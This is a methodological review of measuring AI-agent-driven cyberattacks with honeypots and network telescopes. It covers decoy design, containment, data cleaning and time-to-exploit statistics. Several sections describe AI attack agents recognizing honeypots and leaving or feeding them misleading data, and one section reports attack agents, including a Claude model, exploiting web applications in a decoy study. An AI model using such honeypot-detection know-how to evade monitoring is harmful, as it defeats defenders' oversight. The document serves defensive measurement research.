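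InferD's lack of agent sessions is also weak evidence that agents are rare. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute it mainly to the short observation period and single location. They add that a capable agent could notice that no model is writing the replies and leave. They chose prewritten replies because a live model would give attackers something to manipulate and make the results harder to reproduce. That seems sensible for a decoy AI service, but it makes the decoy less suitable for counting agents.

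### Where to put it and whether to list it

Decoys on the open internet receive plenty of traffic, most of it opportunistic. Nearly every visit to a decoy inside an organization's network deserves attention, but such visits are rare. Internal decoys record only attackers who have already broken in or insiders who wander into them, so their counts depend on how well the organization defends itself. Estimating how common AI agents are therefore requires decoys on the open internet.

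The hosting network also affects how much traffic a decoy receives. Elzer and colleagues put one decoy of each type in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and one of each at a university. The cloud pair received 223,288 requests, compared with 67,599 for the university pair. About 65% of sources contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8% contacted all four.

Izhikevich and colleagues tested how much a search-engine listing matters by letting Censys and Shodan list some honeypots and blocking them from others. Attackers were more likely to target a service that was listed or had previously been listed. But three networks that scanned the unlisted web honeypots avoided every one that Censys had listed.

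Being listed on device search engines introduces two more biases. First, the engines send requests that look like attacks. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) reports that Shodan tried 25 sensitive paths on decoy cameras, and that Censys retrieved details from six kinds of service despite its stated policy against gaining access. A poorly designed classifier would count these requests as exploitation attempts. Second, the engines try to label honeypots, though *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that they probably mislabel some. Shodan publishes a score for how likely an address is to be a honeypot, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect some attack agents to check it automatically. Those agents may never contact the decoy, in which case its logs would not include them.

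The best arrangement is probably to assign identical decoys at random to listed and unlisted groups. The operator can then estimate the effect of listing by comparing the groups, and can record each decoy's honeypot score as it changes.

### Containing the intruder

An intruder who takes over a honeypot can use it to attack other people, so the operator must limit what the honeypot can do. InferD never runs anything a visitor submits. As a second safeguard, the operating system blocks every new outgoing connection from the account that runs the decoys, so a decoy can't open one even if it has a bug. These limits make the decoys less realistic, because an attacker who checks whether an exploit worked will find that it had no effect.

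High-interaction honeypots need stronger isolation because exploits work on them. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu et al., 2026) tested one arrangement as a defense for live web applications. Before the attack, a language model reads the application's code and plans fake pages and credentials. When a visitor uses one of these or sends a recognizable attack, a router diverts all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with its own storage and fake secrets.

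The defense was tested on 40 applications with known critical flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of the real applications without the defense and five with it. The ARTEX framework compromised 20 without it and none with it, though only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defense, its exploit worked on the copy while the real application stayed intact.

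The isolated copy is the useful part for measurement, because a researcher with no live application to protect could expose it alone and record working exploits on real software. Planning the decoys took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 per application, so operators could afford to give each site a different set.

Blocking outgoing traffic biases the measurements in every honeypot design. An agent that needs to download a tool or contact its operator's server from the compromised machine will fail, and its session may end early. The session's length then reflects the containment more than the agent's ability, so the log should record each blocked connection.

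### What to log

An operator studying agents needs to log everything the visitor sends, along with the honeypot's replies and the exact time of each, since the agent's next step may depend on them. The operator should also log the honeypot's software version and instructions, because a change in either could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the attackers.

Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that a standard way of running software in containers replaces every visitor's address with the container system's own. The log looks complete, but all the traffic seems to come from one place. They avoided this error but didn't save the code that visitors submitted to one of the decoys, so they couldn't analyze it later.

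Researchers also have to decide where one session ends and the next begins. Elzer and colleagues group requests that share a source address and a declared client program, and close the session after 30 minutes without a request. This rule counts an agent as two sessions if it waits an hour for human approval, and as many sessions if it changes its address at every step. Storing the raw requests with timestamps lets later researchers apply a different rule.

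### When agents recognize the decoy

Attack agents can already identify some honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite tests in which an agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases with its ordinary instructions and in 97% with instructions written for detecting honeypots.

To see what this does to a count, suppose that N agents reach a decoy and a share d of them recognize it and leave before doing anything that marks them as agents. The operator then counts

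recorded agents = N × (1 − d)

If the true number of agents grows by 50% in a year while the share that detect the honeypot and leave before being counted rises from 20% to 50%, the recorded number falls by 6%. The recorded share of attackers that are agents is also too low, because most scripts don't check for honeypots and so are still counted.

The bias is likely to grow over time, possibly in jumps. Human attackers learn individually to spot decoys, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that once a widely used agent framework includes a detection method, all its users have it at once. If every Rouxii agent left immediately on recognizing a honeypot, the change of instructions would cut the recorded share from 81% to 3%. A software update could therefore cause a sudden drop in recorded agents even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

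Agents often recognize a honeypot too late to hide their visit. They usually identified Honeyval's rule-based honeypots, but still sent them about 31 requests per session. An agent that recognizes one decoy can also be fooled by another. Roh and colleagues instructed their attackers to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts, yet ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those tasks, the same report correctly labeled another item as a decoy.

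Operators can estimate d, the share of agents that recognize a decoy and avoid being counted, by regularly running current attack agents against both their own decoys and real systems. The real systems are necessary because an agent that calls everything a honeypot would otherwise appear to be good at detecting them. Dividing the recorded count by 1 − d then gives a rough correction, as long as the test agents resemble the attackers. The correction works tolerably when d is 50%, which doubles the count. When d is 97%, it multiplies the count by about 33, and an error of one percentage point in d would change that factor to 25 or 50.

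### Shared platforms and public funding

Few groups can run varied decoys in many networks by themselves. *Holoscope* (Sordello, Mellia and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that spreads the work over ten organizations in Europe, Brazil and the United States, which together contribute about 11,500 addresses. Each organization provides a machine, and a central server installs the telescope or honeypot software over an encrypted link. The machines can't reach one another through that link, which limits the damage if an intruder takes one over. The platform also blocks outgoing traffic from the passive addresses and limits how fast the honeypots can send traffic, so that attackers can't use them to flood a victim.

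In August 2025, Sordello and colleagues ran the same simple responder on 16 addresses in Turin and 16 in Microsoft's cloud in the eastern United States. The Turin addresses received about twice as much traffic, and senders tried a different mix of ports at each site. A team that estimated traffic at one site from the other could have been wrong by a factor of two, so a shared platform is worth having even when every site runs the same decoy.

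In May 2026 Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed that governments and philanthropists fund research on honeypots designed for agents. They argue that the results would benefit everyone, while no single company has much reason to pay for them yet. They also want existing honeypot operators to start recording signs of agent activity, and governments to encourage commercial products by buying them early. Their cost estimates vary widely:

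| Honeypot | Setup cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fake credentials that raise an alarm when used | $50 | $1,200 |
| T-Pot, a ready-made bundle of low-interaction decoys | $300–2,200 | $13,000–14,000 |
| Palisade Research's SSH honeypot, adapted to detect agents | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Self-built high-interaction SSH honeypot | $67,000–115,000 | $61,000–120,000 |

Amazon's MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of sensors, costs an estimated $11–30 million a year. Adding agent detection to an existing type of honeypot costs about $10,000 in the first year, so money is probably not the main reason for the lack of data on agents. Operators could start with the honeypots they already run.

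The proposal acknowledges that funding can't remove every limit of honeypots. Agents may imitate people or scripts, and those that recognize a honeypot may feed it misleading data. Public funding could make honeypots easier to recognize if it produced one standard open-source decoy, since Rouxii's 97% figure was for open-source honeypots. Funders would do better to pay for tools that generate many different decoys, and for regular tests of how often current agents recognize them.

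## Cleaning the data and setting a baseline

Even a well-placed sensor mostly records traffic that has nothing to do with AI agents. To find out whether agents have changed attacks, an analyst must remove the traffic that isn't an attack and compare the rest with earlier years. An error in either step can produce a trend that is easily mistaken for an effect of AI agents.

### Backscatter and forged addresses

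TCP backscatter is easy to remove because a scanner opens with a SYN packet, whereas a flooded victim replies with another type, usually a SYN-ACK. Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues (2024), in *Have you SYN me?*, kept only the SYN packets from ten years of telescope traffic. This discarded few scans, since more than 98% of TCP scans use SYNs.

In 2025, backscatter made up less than 1% of the packets at a telescope run by NICT, Japan's national institute for communications research. It matters more when counting sources, because an increase in denial-of-service floods would look like new attackers arriving.

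A SYN can also carry a forged source address. Scanners usually use their real address so that they receive the reply. However, the number of sources at NICT's telescope rose sharply in December 2020, and *Darknet Grows Darker*, by Kasama, Mori and colleagues, traced the rise to scans with forged addresses. An analyst who missed this could have reported a large new botnet. Forged addresses also distort maps of where attacks come from, so CAIDA filters out probable forgeries before it assigns traffic to countries and networks, according to *Chocolatine* (2019).

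### Research and commercial scanners

Universities and security companies scan the whole internet for legitimate reasons. Griffioen and colleagues found that organizations that publicly announce their scanning were 0.16% of the sources in their data but sent 33% of the packets. The researchers warn that anyone who leaves this traffic in is essentially studying scans by other researchers and security companies.

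NICT removes survey traffic with two rules. If an organization publishes its scanning addresses, or a reverse lookup of the address reveals the owner, NICT labels the traffic as a known survey. In 2025 it identified 87 such organizations, which sent 34% of all packets. NICT labels an address as an unknown survey if, in one day, the address contacts at least 30 ports and sends at least 300,000 packets. About 2,500 addresses met this second rule and accounted for another 21% of packets.

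Between 2024 and 2025, total packets per NICT address rose by 3%, but the packets left after removing surveys rose by about 17%, because the survey share fell from 60% to 55%. Some of that 17% rise could be an artifact of the second rule. If an organization spreads the same survey over more machines, each machine may fall below 300,000 packets a day, and its traffic then counts as attacks. Packets from unknown surveys fell by nearly a third that year, which is consistent with this explanation.

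The second rule could also discard AI-driven traffic, because an AI agent that ran a fast scanner against 30 ports would qualify as a survey. Labeling survey traffic is safer than deleting it, because others can then repeat the analysis with it included.

Lists of known scanners go out of date quickly. NICT found 62 scanning organizations in the first quarter of 2025 and 78 in the third. A 2026 list applied to traffic from 2021 would miss scanners that had since closed or moved. The 2021 data would then keep more survey traffic than the 2026 data, and growth in attacks would look too small.

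### Names that senders give themselves

A web request normally includes a user agent, a line of text that names the program making the request, but the sender can write anything there. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials*, published in August 2026, describes scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. The scanners were looking for passwords and cloud keys in files exposed by badly configured websites. The name they used for Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, matched the real one exactly.

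Requests using six of the names came from the same 824 addresses in almost identical volumes. They all shared one fingerprint, a pattern in how a program builds its web requests. Markovic (2026) reports in *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* that the same fingerprint had appeared with more than 1,500 different user agents in 90 days, most of them naming ordinary browsers. None of the 824 addresses was in the ranges that the AI companies publish for their crawlers. The real ClaudeBot requested no credential files over the same period.

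The evidence shows only that somebody's scanner switches between false names in its user agent. Whether an AI wrote or ran that scanner is unknown. A study that identified AI by user agent would have wrongly recorded many attacks by well-known AI companies.

Checking a crawler's address against the published ranges exposes this kind of impostor. It doesn't help find attackers' agents, because attackers have no reason to run them from a crawler's addresses. Research scanners are worth checking the same way, because an attacker could use a survey company's name to be filtered out.

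### Grouping addresses by operator

The 824 addresses were spread over 795 /24 blocks. Their shared fingerprint and matched volumes suggest a single operator, but counting addresses would give 824 attackers, and counting blocks would give 795.

Changing addresses similarly inflate counts of infected home devices. In late May and early June 2025, NICT recorded a surge in Japan of up to 12,700 apparently infected devices a day. When its researchers contacted recent sources directly, they found only about 600 new video recorders of the type involved, and concluded that address changes had probably inflated the count.

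Operators can also divide one scan between many machines, and ZMap, a fast scanning program, has a feature for this. The number of machines scanning Griffioen and colleagues' telescope with ZMap rose from 25,809 in 2023 to 41,038 in 2024, while the number of packets they sent fell. Unless machines sharing a scan are grouped, this looks like a 59% increase in scanners. An operator who scans from one machine and attacks from another may also be counted twice.

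Too much grouping is also a mistake. If everyone who downloads a public tool shares a fingerprint, grouping by that fingerprint alone would merge unrelated attackers into one. A good grouping rule requires several traits to match, such as the fingerprint, targets and timing. The results should include the ungrouped count as well.

### A few senders dominate

*Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (Ismail, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) examines a ten-day sample of about 22 million packets from Merit's telescope in January 2025. The top 1% of sources, 392 addresses, sent 81% of the packets. One network sent over 5 million packets in a burst on 16 January, nearly a quarter of the total.

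The 22 million packets must be a small extract. *Merit Network Telescope* reports over 7 billion packets from 52 one-hour samples in 2024. At that rate, 22 million would arrive in about ten minutes. How the extract was drawn could have affected the 81% figure, but larger datasets are even more uneven. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Scanned*, Koursiounis (2024) analyzed two months of traffic, with about 10 billion packets in each, and found that 1% of addresses sent about 97% of the traffic in both months.

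When traffic is this concentrated, a few machines can produce a record volume. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield Honeypot Log Volume Increase* describes a surge in 2025 at honeypots run by one of the center's analysts. Web logs of more than 1 GB a day became common, then several honeypots passed 20 GB, and one recorded nearly 58 GB in a day, compared with a previous record of about 35 GB.

Two /24 blocks, with eight active addresses between them, sent about half of the requests that the analyst listed. About 97% of the requests were for two web paths, one of them associated with scans for a 2021 flaw in SonicWall security devices. Billions of copies of the same two requests point to a simple script rather than an agent that adapts to what it finds. But the heavy senders don't account for the whole increase. The analyst removed every block that had generated more than a million log entries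 in a day, and the remaining traffic had still clearly risen.

A dominant sender can also make traffic appear to decline when it stops. In *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, one network supplied between 41% and 74% of the packets at one cloud provider on the days it was active. When it stopped, traffic at that provider appeared to fall steeply. Reports should therefore give totals both with and without the largest operators, alongside the median per source.

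### Sensor changes and outages

Merit's archive goes back to October 2005 and holds 474 terabytes of compressed records, according to Merit Network (2026). *Merit Network Telescope* reports that 28,549 hourly files are missing up to June 2025, about one in six. For 2012, roughly nine in ten are missing.

Treating those hours as zeros would make 2012 look almost free of attacks. Leaving them out is better but can still bias the result, because some gaps occurred when a spike in traffic overwhelmed the recording system, so the archive may lack some of its busiest hours. Honeypots can also lose data this way if a surge like the one in 2025 fills their disks.

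Changes in a telescope's size are another problem. Merit's telescope shrank in 2018 from a /8 to a /13. *Merit Network Telescope* calls this a 60% reduction, but going from a full /8 to a /13 removes 97% of the addresses. The telescope had about 1.2 million addresses before the change if the 60% is right, and 16.8 million if it was a full /8, so an analyst's figure for packets per address before 2018 could be wrong by a factor of 14. Even dividing by the correct size wouldn't make counts of sources comparable, because they don't shrink in proportion to the telescope. The safest comparison uses only the addresses that stayed in the telescope throughout.

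Network filters can remove a whole type of attack from a telescope's data. The networks that host Griffioen and colleagues' telescope began blocking ports 23 and 445 in 2016. Port 23 is used for Telnet, Mirai's main target. Anyone unaware of the block would conclude from the data that attacks on Telnet ended just as Mirai was spreading. At NICT's telescope, Telnet was still the most attacked service in 2025.

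Changes in counting rules can also create false jumps. In its report for 2024, NICT began counting every packet, including some noise it had previously excluded, and recalculated all its earlier totals. A series that combines figures from older and newer reports would show an artificial rise.

Even if a sensor is perfectly stable, events at the other end of the connection can change the traffic it records. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Apr-Jun 2025)* (2025) describes fluctuations in traffic from Iran during the conflict with Israel that June. The RapperBot botnet's control servers went silent in August 2025, around the time US prosecutors announced charges against its operator.

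### Automation before language models

In the early 2000s, worms that spread between Windows machines dominated the traffic to unused addresses. A later worm, Conficker, still accounted for 41.7% of the scans that Zakir Durumeric's team recorded in a 2014 study. The fast scanners ZMap and Masscan came out in 2013 and 2014. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have since used ZMap for hundreds of papers and that more than a dozen security companies have built products on it.

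Mirai followed in August 2016 and infected hundreds of thousands of devices in less than a day. NICT's telescope received traffic from 3 million addresses a day at the peak that year. By the end of 2023, the daily number of addresses had fallen to about 400,000, while the number of packets had grown several-fold. Whether scanning appears to have grown over that period therefore depends on whether one counts addresses or packets.

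The next table combines Griffioen and colleagues' results with NICT's. A source counts as a scan if it reaches at least 100 of the telescope's addresses at a minimum speed. Reaching that many requires trying about six million addresses across the internet, so an agent that tried a few thousand would not appear in the scan column.

| Year | Packets a day, Griffioen and colleagues | Scans a month, Griffioen and colleagues | Packets per address in the year, NICT |
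|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11 million | 33,000 | – |
| 2016 | 19 million | 38,000 | 0.53 million |
| 2018 | 133 million | 137,000 | 0.81 million |
| 2020 | 283 million | 222,000 | 1.85 million |
| 2022 | 285 million | 777,000 | 1.83 million |
| 2023 | 402 million | 727,000 | 2.26 million |
| 2024 | 345 million | 1.3 million | 2.43 million |

The number of packets reaching Griffioen and colleagues' telescope rose 26-fold between 2015 and 2020, before AI agents could have contributed, and by only about a fifth from 2020 to 2024. Comparing only 2015 with 2024 would show a thirtyfold rise but hide that nearly all of it had happened by 2020.

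From 2016 to 2023, traffic rose about fourfold at NICT's telescope and 21-fold at the other. Part of the gap comes from the blocked ports, 23 and 445. Telnet, which uses port 23, received 53% of NICT's packets in 2016 but only about 10% in 2023, so leaving out these two ports alone raises NICT's measured growth from fourfold to about ninefold.

The range of ports scanned also widened early. The share of sources that scanned only one port fell from 83% in 2015 to 74% in 2020 and 65% in 2022. Survey companies have widened the range further since then. Palo Alto Networks, the largest known scanner at NICT's telescope, went from scanning about 41,000 ports in 2024 to over 65,000 in 2025. A rise in the number of ports scanned is therefore poor evidence of AI unless analysts have removed the survey traffic.

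Unfamiliar tools are also an unreliable sign of AI. An agent could write its own scanner, but existing scanners and botnets also change their traits. Griffioen and colleagues could match 95% of packets to four well-known tools in early 2022, but under 40% in 2024. They attribute part of the fall to scanning organizations no longer using the version of ZMap that puts a fixed, recognizable number in every packet. In November 2023, the InfectedSlurs botnet dropped the header pattern that identifies Mirai and its relatives, and the number of Mirai infections in Japan appeared to fall although the devices remained infected.

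Short samples are unreliable because weekly traffic varies widely. In more than half of the internet's /16 blocks, scanning typically changed by a factor of two or more from one week to the next. Scanning prompted by a new vulnerability usually returned to normal within weeks. Griffioen and colleagues used 29 to 61 days from each year, so the drop from 2023 to 2024 may partly reflect which weeks they chose.

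### A comparison that skipped the cleaning

*Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data* (Carbajal, Faultersack and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 million packets from Merit's telescope in 2021 with 96 million from 2025, and called the later traffic AI-assisted. The share of traffic sent to ports used by industrial control systems rose from 0.82% to 1.51%.

Nothing in their method tests for AI. The cleaning they describe removes malformed packets but not survey scanners, which were adding ports during those years and could have raised the industrial share on their own. The samples are also short. Each year's 96 million packets are spread over 12 days, but Merit's telescope is so busy that they amount to only 42 minutes of traffic in 2021 and 36 minutes in 2025.

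Carbajal and colleagues also report that 97% of the 2025 bot traffic would evade a detector based on the 2021 data. Their simulated detector raises an alarm when the whole telescope receives more than 57,102 packets in a second. Traffic in 2025 averaged about 43,900 packets per second, so the 97% mainly reflects how rarely total traffic exceeded that threshold and isn't evidence that AI was used to hide the traffic. Industrial systems may be attracting more attackers, but this comparison can't distinguish that from the growth of surveys.

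### A checklist for the baseline

A baseline that other researchers can compare across years should meet these conditions:

1. It uses the same addresses in every year, and its documentation lists every blocked port and every change in how the sensor replies.
2. Each hour has a label of complete, partial or missing, and no gap counts as zero.
3. The operator keeps the raw records and runs one version of the cleaning code over all of them.
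4. Survey labels come from lists dated to the year of the traffic, and the results appear with and without surveys.
5. No label depends on a user agent alone.
6. The results give packets, sources and estimated operators separately, with the grouping rule written out.
7. The results also appear without the top 1% of sources, and they state the largest operator's share.
8. The data include several full years from before 2023, so that any test for change can take ordinary variation into account.
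9. A dated log records outside events, such as major vulnerability disclosures, botnet shutdowns, wars and the sensor's first listing in a search engine.

Few existing archives meet all nine criteria. An operator starting now can't collect data from before 2023, but could use an older telescope's records for that period and run the new sensor alongside it for a year to learn how their counts differ.

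## Measuring the time from disclosure to first attack

With a stable baseline, an analyst can ask whether attackers are getting faster. The usual measure is time to exploit, and security companies disagree about AI's effect on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. A month later, Rapid7 reported that attackers took an average of three days to exploit newly disclosed flaws. But Rapid7 vice president Christiaan Beek said that AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized" and that the real explosion was in using AI to find flaws (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

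A company can measure very short delays between disclosure and first attack without attributing them to AI. Results also depend heavily on how a study defines the delay and collects its data.

### When the clock starts and stops

Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, use a model from Carnegie Mellon University that divides the life of a vulnerability into six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix becomes ready, the public learns of the flaw, users install the fix, somebody publishes an exploit, and attackers use one. These events can happen in many orders, and some have no single date. For example, open-source developers may work on a fix in a public code repository before anyone announces the flaw. Small attacks exploiting Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in the widely used Java component Log4j, reportedly began shortly after proposed changes appeared in a public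 repository.

Studies also use different end points, which can be the first scan for the affected software, the first exploitation attempt or the first successful break-in.

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP that its maintainers patched on 21 October 2026. The flaws had been in the code for years when an audit in August, paid for by OpenAI, used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit them. Details leaked before the planned release, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026).

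Three groups of sensors recorded the attacks. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, dates the first attempt against the company's MadPot decoys to 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) covers a much smaller set of honeypots, and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) includes data from sensors that run vulnerable software.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Distance from CVE publication |
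|---|---|---|
| PHP's maintainers reserve the CVE numbers | 12 October, 21:03 | 8.7 days before |
| First attempt at MadPot | 17 October | About 4 days before |
| First request resembling the exploit at OffSeq | 20 October, 21:57 | 16 hours before |
| First related activity at GreyNoise | 21 October, 08:36 | 5 hours before |
| First CVE record goes public | 21 October, 13:48 | – |
| First request with the exploit's key field at OffSeq | 21 October, 16:21 | 2.5 hours after |
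| CISA lists the flaws as exploited | 26 October | About 5 days after |
| First success against a GreyNoise sensor | 28 October, 05:14 | 6.6 days after |

Depending on the row, attackers began four days before publication or succeeded nearly a week after it. OffSeq's data alone give two possible answers. OffSeq has less confidence in its earlier request, which fitted one documented way of triggering the flaws but lacked a field that the main technique needs. Counting only requests with that field is unlikely to produce false matches, because OffSeq's decoys had received none in the previous six weeks, but it may miss early experiments.

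Attempts also far outnumbered successes. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, logged thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by late that day. On 22 October officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that none had worked yet, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). By 28 October attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026).

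By then GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from one address. These counts don't give a success rate, because an attempt can succeed only on the sensors that run vulnerable software.

### Dates from databases

Public databases are a convenient source of disclosure dates, but they often list flaws late. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* reports that flaws from 2024 and 2025 reached the US National Vulnerability Database an average of 15.2 days after their first disclosure. If a study used the database date as the disclosure date, an attack ten days after the actual disclosure would appear to come about five days before it. If the database then began listing flaws sooner, the measured time to exploit would lengthen even though attackers hadn't changed.

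CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities is similarly unreliable as an end date. Of the 63 vulnerabilities that Pauley and colleagues studied, 44 were on the list, and their telescope had recorded attacks on 26 of those before CISA added them. The list still lags behind attacks in 2026. GreyNoise followed one attacker who targeted flaws in Ubiquiti network devices 11 days before CISA listed them, and flaws in the code-hosting program Gitea 26 days before. Five other vulnerabilities the attacker used weren't on the list when GreyNoise published its findings.

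The time to first attack also depends on the kind of software. An earlier study based on antivirus data found that attackers exploited 93% of vulnerabilities within a week of publication. Pauley and colleagues found much slower exploitation, which they attribute partly to the difference between malware on personal computers and attacks over a network. The gap between the two results is therefore not good evidence that attackers slowed down.

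### Why an average can be negative

The security firm Mandiant found that the mean time to exploit has become negative, according to GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops*. Even with a negative mean, most first attacks can come after disclosure. The same page quotes another firm, VulnCheck, which found that for 29% of the known exploited vulnerabilities in its 2025 data, the first known attack came on or before publication day.

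The two results come from different datasets, but a single dataset could produce both. Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws 1, 5, 20, 60 and 200 days after disclosure. The mean delay is 57 days and the median is 20. Now suppose the dataset also includes a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix, and that they first exploited it 400 days before disclosure. The mean falls to −19 days and the median to 12.5, although attackers exploited five of the six flaws only after disclosure.

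A positive delay depends partly on how quickly attackers react to the disclosure, while a negative delay depends on how long they can use a flaw before somebody discovers and announces it. Better detection by defenders would bring a negative delay closer to zero. Studies should therefore report the share of zero-days (flaws attacked before disclosure) separately and calculate the typical delay from the remaining flaws.

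### When a study ends too soon

Recently disclosed flaws cause another error because attackers have had less time to exploit them. Suppose that in every group of five flaws, the first attacks come 1, 5, 20, 60 and 200 days after disclosure. An analyst who waits a year finds all five attacks and a median delay of 20 days. An analyst who checks a newer group 30 days after disclosure finds only the first three, with a median of 5 days. Time to exploit seems to have fallen by three quarters, even though attackers were equally fast in both groups.

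Limited follow-up also distorts other summary statistics. The mean falls from 57 days to 9, and the share of attacks that began within a week rises from 40% to 67%. Statisticians call this right truncation because the sample leaves out every delay longer than the follow-up period.

Analysts can solve this by including the flaws that nobody has attacked yet. In the newer group, two of the five flaws had gone at least 30 days without an attack, so they rank at the long end and the middle value is 20 days again. Survival analysis, a set of methods common in medical research, extends this approach to flaws tracked for different lengths of time.

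Attackers never use most flaws, so the median time from disclosure to first attack over all flaws may not exist. A better statistic is the share of all comparable flaws that attackers tried to exploit within a fixed period after disclosure, such as 30 days. Every flaw in every year compared then needs at least 30 days of follow-up.

Even a check that runs for 30 days after disclosure can miss important attacks. Pauley and colleagues' telescope recorded the first attack on a flaw in the Apache web server after about a day, but the first on a flaw in Dahua cameras came after 523 days. A 30-day check would also have missed the attacks on a flaw in Hikvision cameras, which the telescope first recorded after 30 days and four hours. Those attacks eventually made up about a fifth of all the attempts in the study.

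Truncation could affect Rapid7's third-quarter results. The company tracked 43 newly exploited vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week of disclosure. Suppose disclosures are spread evenly, the five delays are the same as before, and a company counts only flaws disclosed and exploited within the same 90-day quarter. It would record nearly all the one-day attacks, a third of the 60-day attacks and none of the 200-day attacks. It would find that 64% of attacks began within a week, although the true share is 40%. A company that counted every flaw first exploited during the quarter, regardless of when it was disclosed, would avoid this error as long as the rate of disclosures stayed constant.

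Rapid7's three-day "average" is also more likely to be a median than a mean. If 29% of the flaws took more than a week, they would add at least two days to the mean, so the rest would have to average less than a day and a half for the mean to be three days.

### Finding earlier attacks in stored traffic

Security companies detect known exploits with signatures, rules that match their characteristic traffic. A signature for a new flaw usually appears after disclosure, so a sensor that checks only live traffic can't recognize attacks that came before the signature. If the operator has stored the raw traffic, an analyst can find those attacks by running the new signature over it.

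Pauley and colleagues measured the time from disclosure to first attack using traffic from DScope, their telescope in Amazon's cloud, which collected 3 terabytes of data at 5 million addresses from March 2021 to March 2023. They searched all of it with Cisco's signatures for vulnerabilities published during those two years, after changing the signatures to match traffic on any port. When a signature matched traffic from before its release, they checked the traffic by hand and dropped vulnerabilities whose signatures gave false matches.

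This left 146,000 exploitation attempts against the 63 vulnerabilities. They came from about 3,600 of the 15 million addresses that contacted the telescope, so attacks on new flaws were a tiny part of the traffic. For 90% of the vulnerabilities, the first attack came after publication.

Log4Shell shows how much the stored traffic matters. The earliest attacks in the archive came about three hours after the flaw was published. Cisco released signatures for it in five batches, as attackers used new variants of the exploit. The last batch came out 90 days after publication but matched stored traffic from little more than a day after publication. Without the archive, the first attack with that variant would have been dated about three months too late.

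A flaw in Citrix NetScaler Gateway, CVE-2026-88771, is a more recent example. On 24 September 2026, one address contacted a GreyNoise sensor and began trying to exploit the flaw 11 seconds later. GreyNoise labeled the address malicious within seconds because of its behavior, but only a small group knew which flaw it was using. Citrix publicly disclosed the flaw on 27 September. GreyNoise released a signature less than five hours later, and a search of its stored sessions matched only the traffic from 24 September.

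Time to exploit was therefore about −3.3 days. With live detection alone, GreyNoise couldn't have recorded an attack on this specific flaw until almost five hours after disclosure. The 11 seconds between first contact and attempted exploitation suggest automation, though not necessarily AI, since a script could easily be that fast.

Stored traffic can also contain attacks that are early only by accident. In 2022 Atlassian disclosed a flaw in its Confluence software, CVE-2022-26134. Pauley and colleagues found matching traffic from the start of their archive, more than a year before disclosure. The senders were trying a general attack on a programming component that many applications use, and it would have worked on Confluence even though they weren't targeting it. Recording this traffic as the first attack is correct for studying when Confluence servers were at risk, but misleading for studying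 how quickly attackers learned of the flaw.

Archives make comparisons between years harder in one respect, because analysts have had years to write signatures for old flaws and find the earliest attacks on them, but have only begun searching for attacks on the newest flaws. Recent delays may therefore look too long, whereas truncation makes them look too short. A fair comparison would allow the same amount of time after each disclosure for writing signatures.

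### Surges before disclosure

GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* also looks for warnings that come before a flaw is disclosed. It covers 147.8 million sessions aimed at the products of 18 network equipment vendors over 103 days, from December 2025 to March 2026. GreyNoise detected 104 surges in activity, 68 of which came before the disclosure of a new CVE from the same vendor, by a median of 11 days.

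Those 68 surges were about 65% of the total, but some may have preceded a disclosure by chance, since a vendor that discloses flaws every few weeks will nearly always have another disclosure coming up. According to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures*, about half the surges preceded a disclosure within three weeks, "36% more" than would happen by chance.

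That phrase is ambiguous. If it means 1.36 times the chance rate, the chance rate is about 37%, and the excess over chance is about 14 of the 104 surges. If it means 36 percentage points above the chance rate, the chance rate is about 14%, and the excess is 37 surges.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that nearly two-thirds of the surges were followed by disclosures within six weeks, so the 65% figure shouldn't be compared with a three-week chance rate. If disclosures came at random, the chance of none in six weeks would be the square of the chance of none in three. A three-week chance rate of 37% would then become 60% over six weeks, and a rate of 14% would become 26%. The 65% result would be barely above chance in the first case and far above it in the second. Vendors don't disclose at random, so these are only rough estimates, but GreyNoise's result is hard to judge without the exact six-week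 chance rate.

The 68 surges correspond to only 33 vulnerabilities, so they also aren't 68 independent confirmations. Eight of them preceded the disclosure of a single Cisco flaw, CVE-2026-20127, the earliest by 39 days. Cybersecurity Dive describes this as exploitation of the flaw, but GreyNoise describes it as activity targeting Cisco products.

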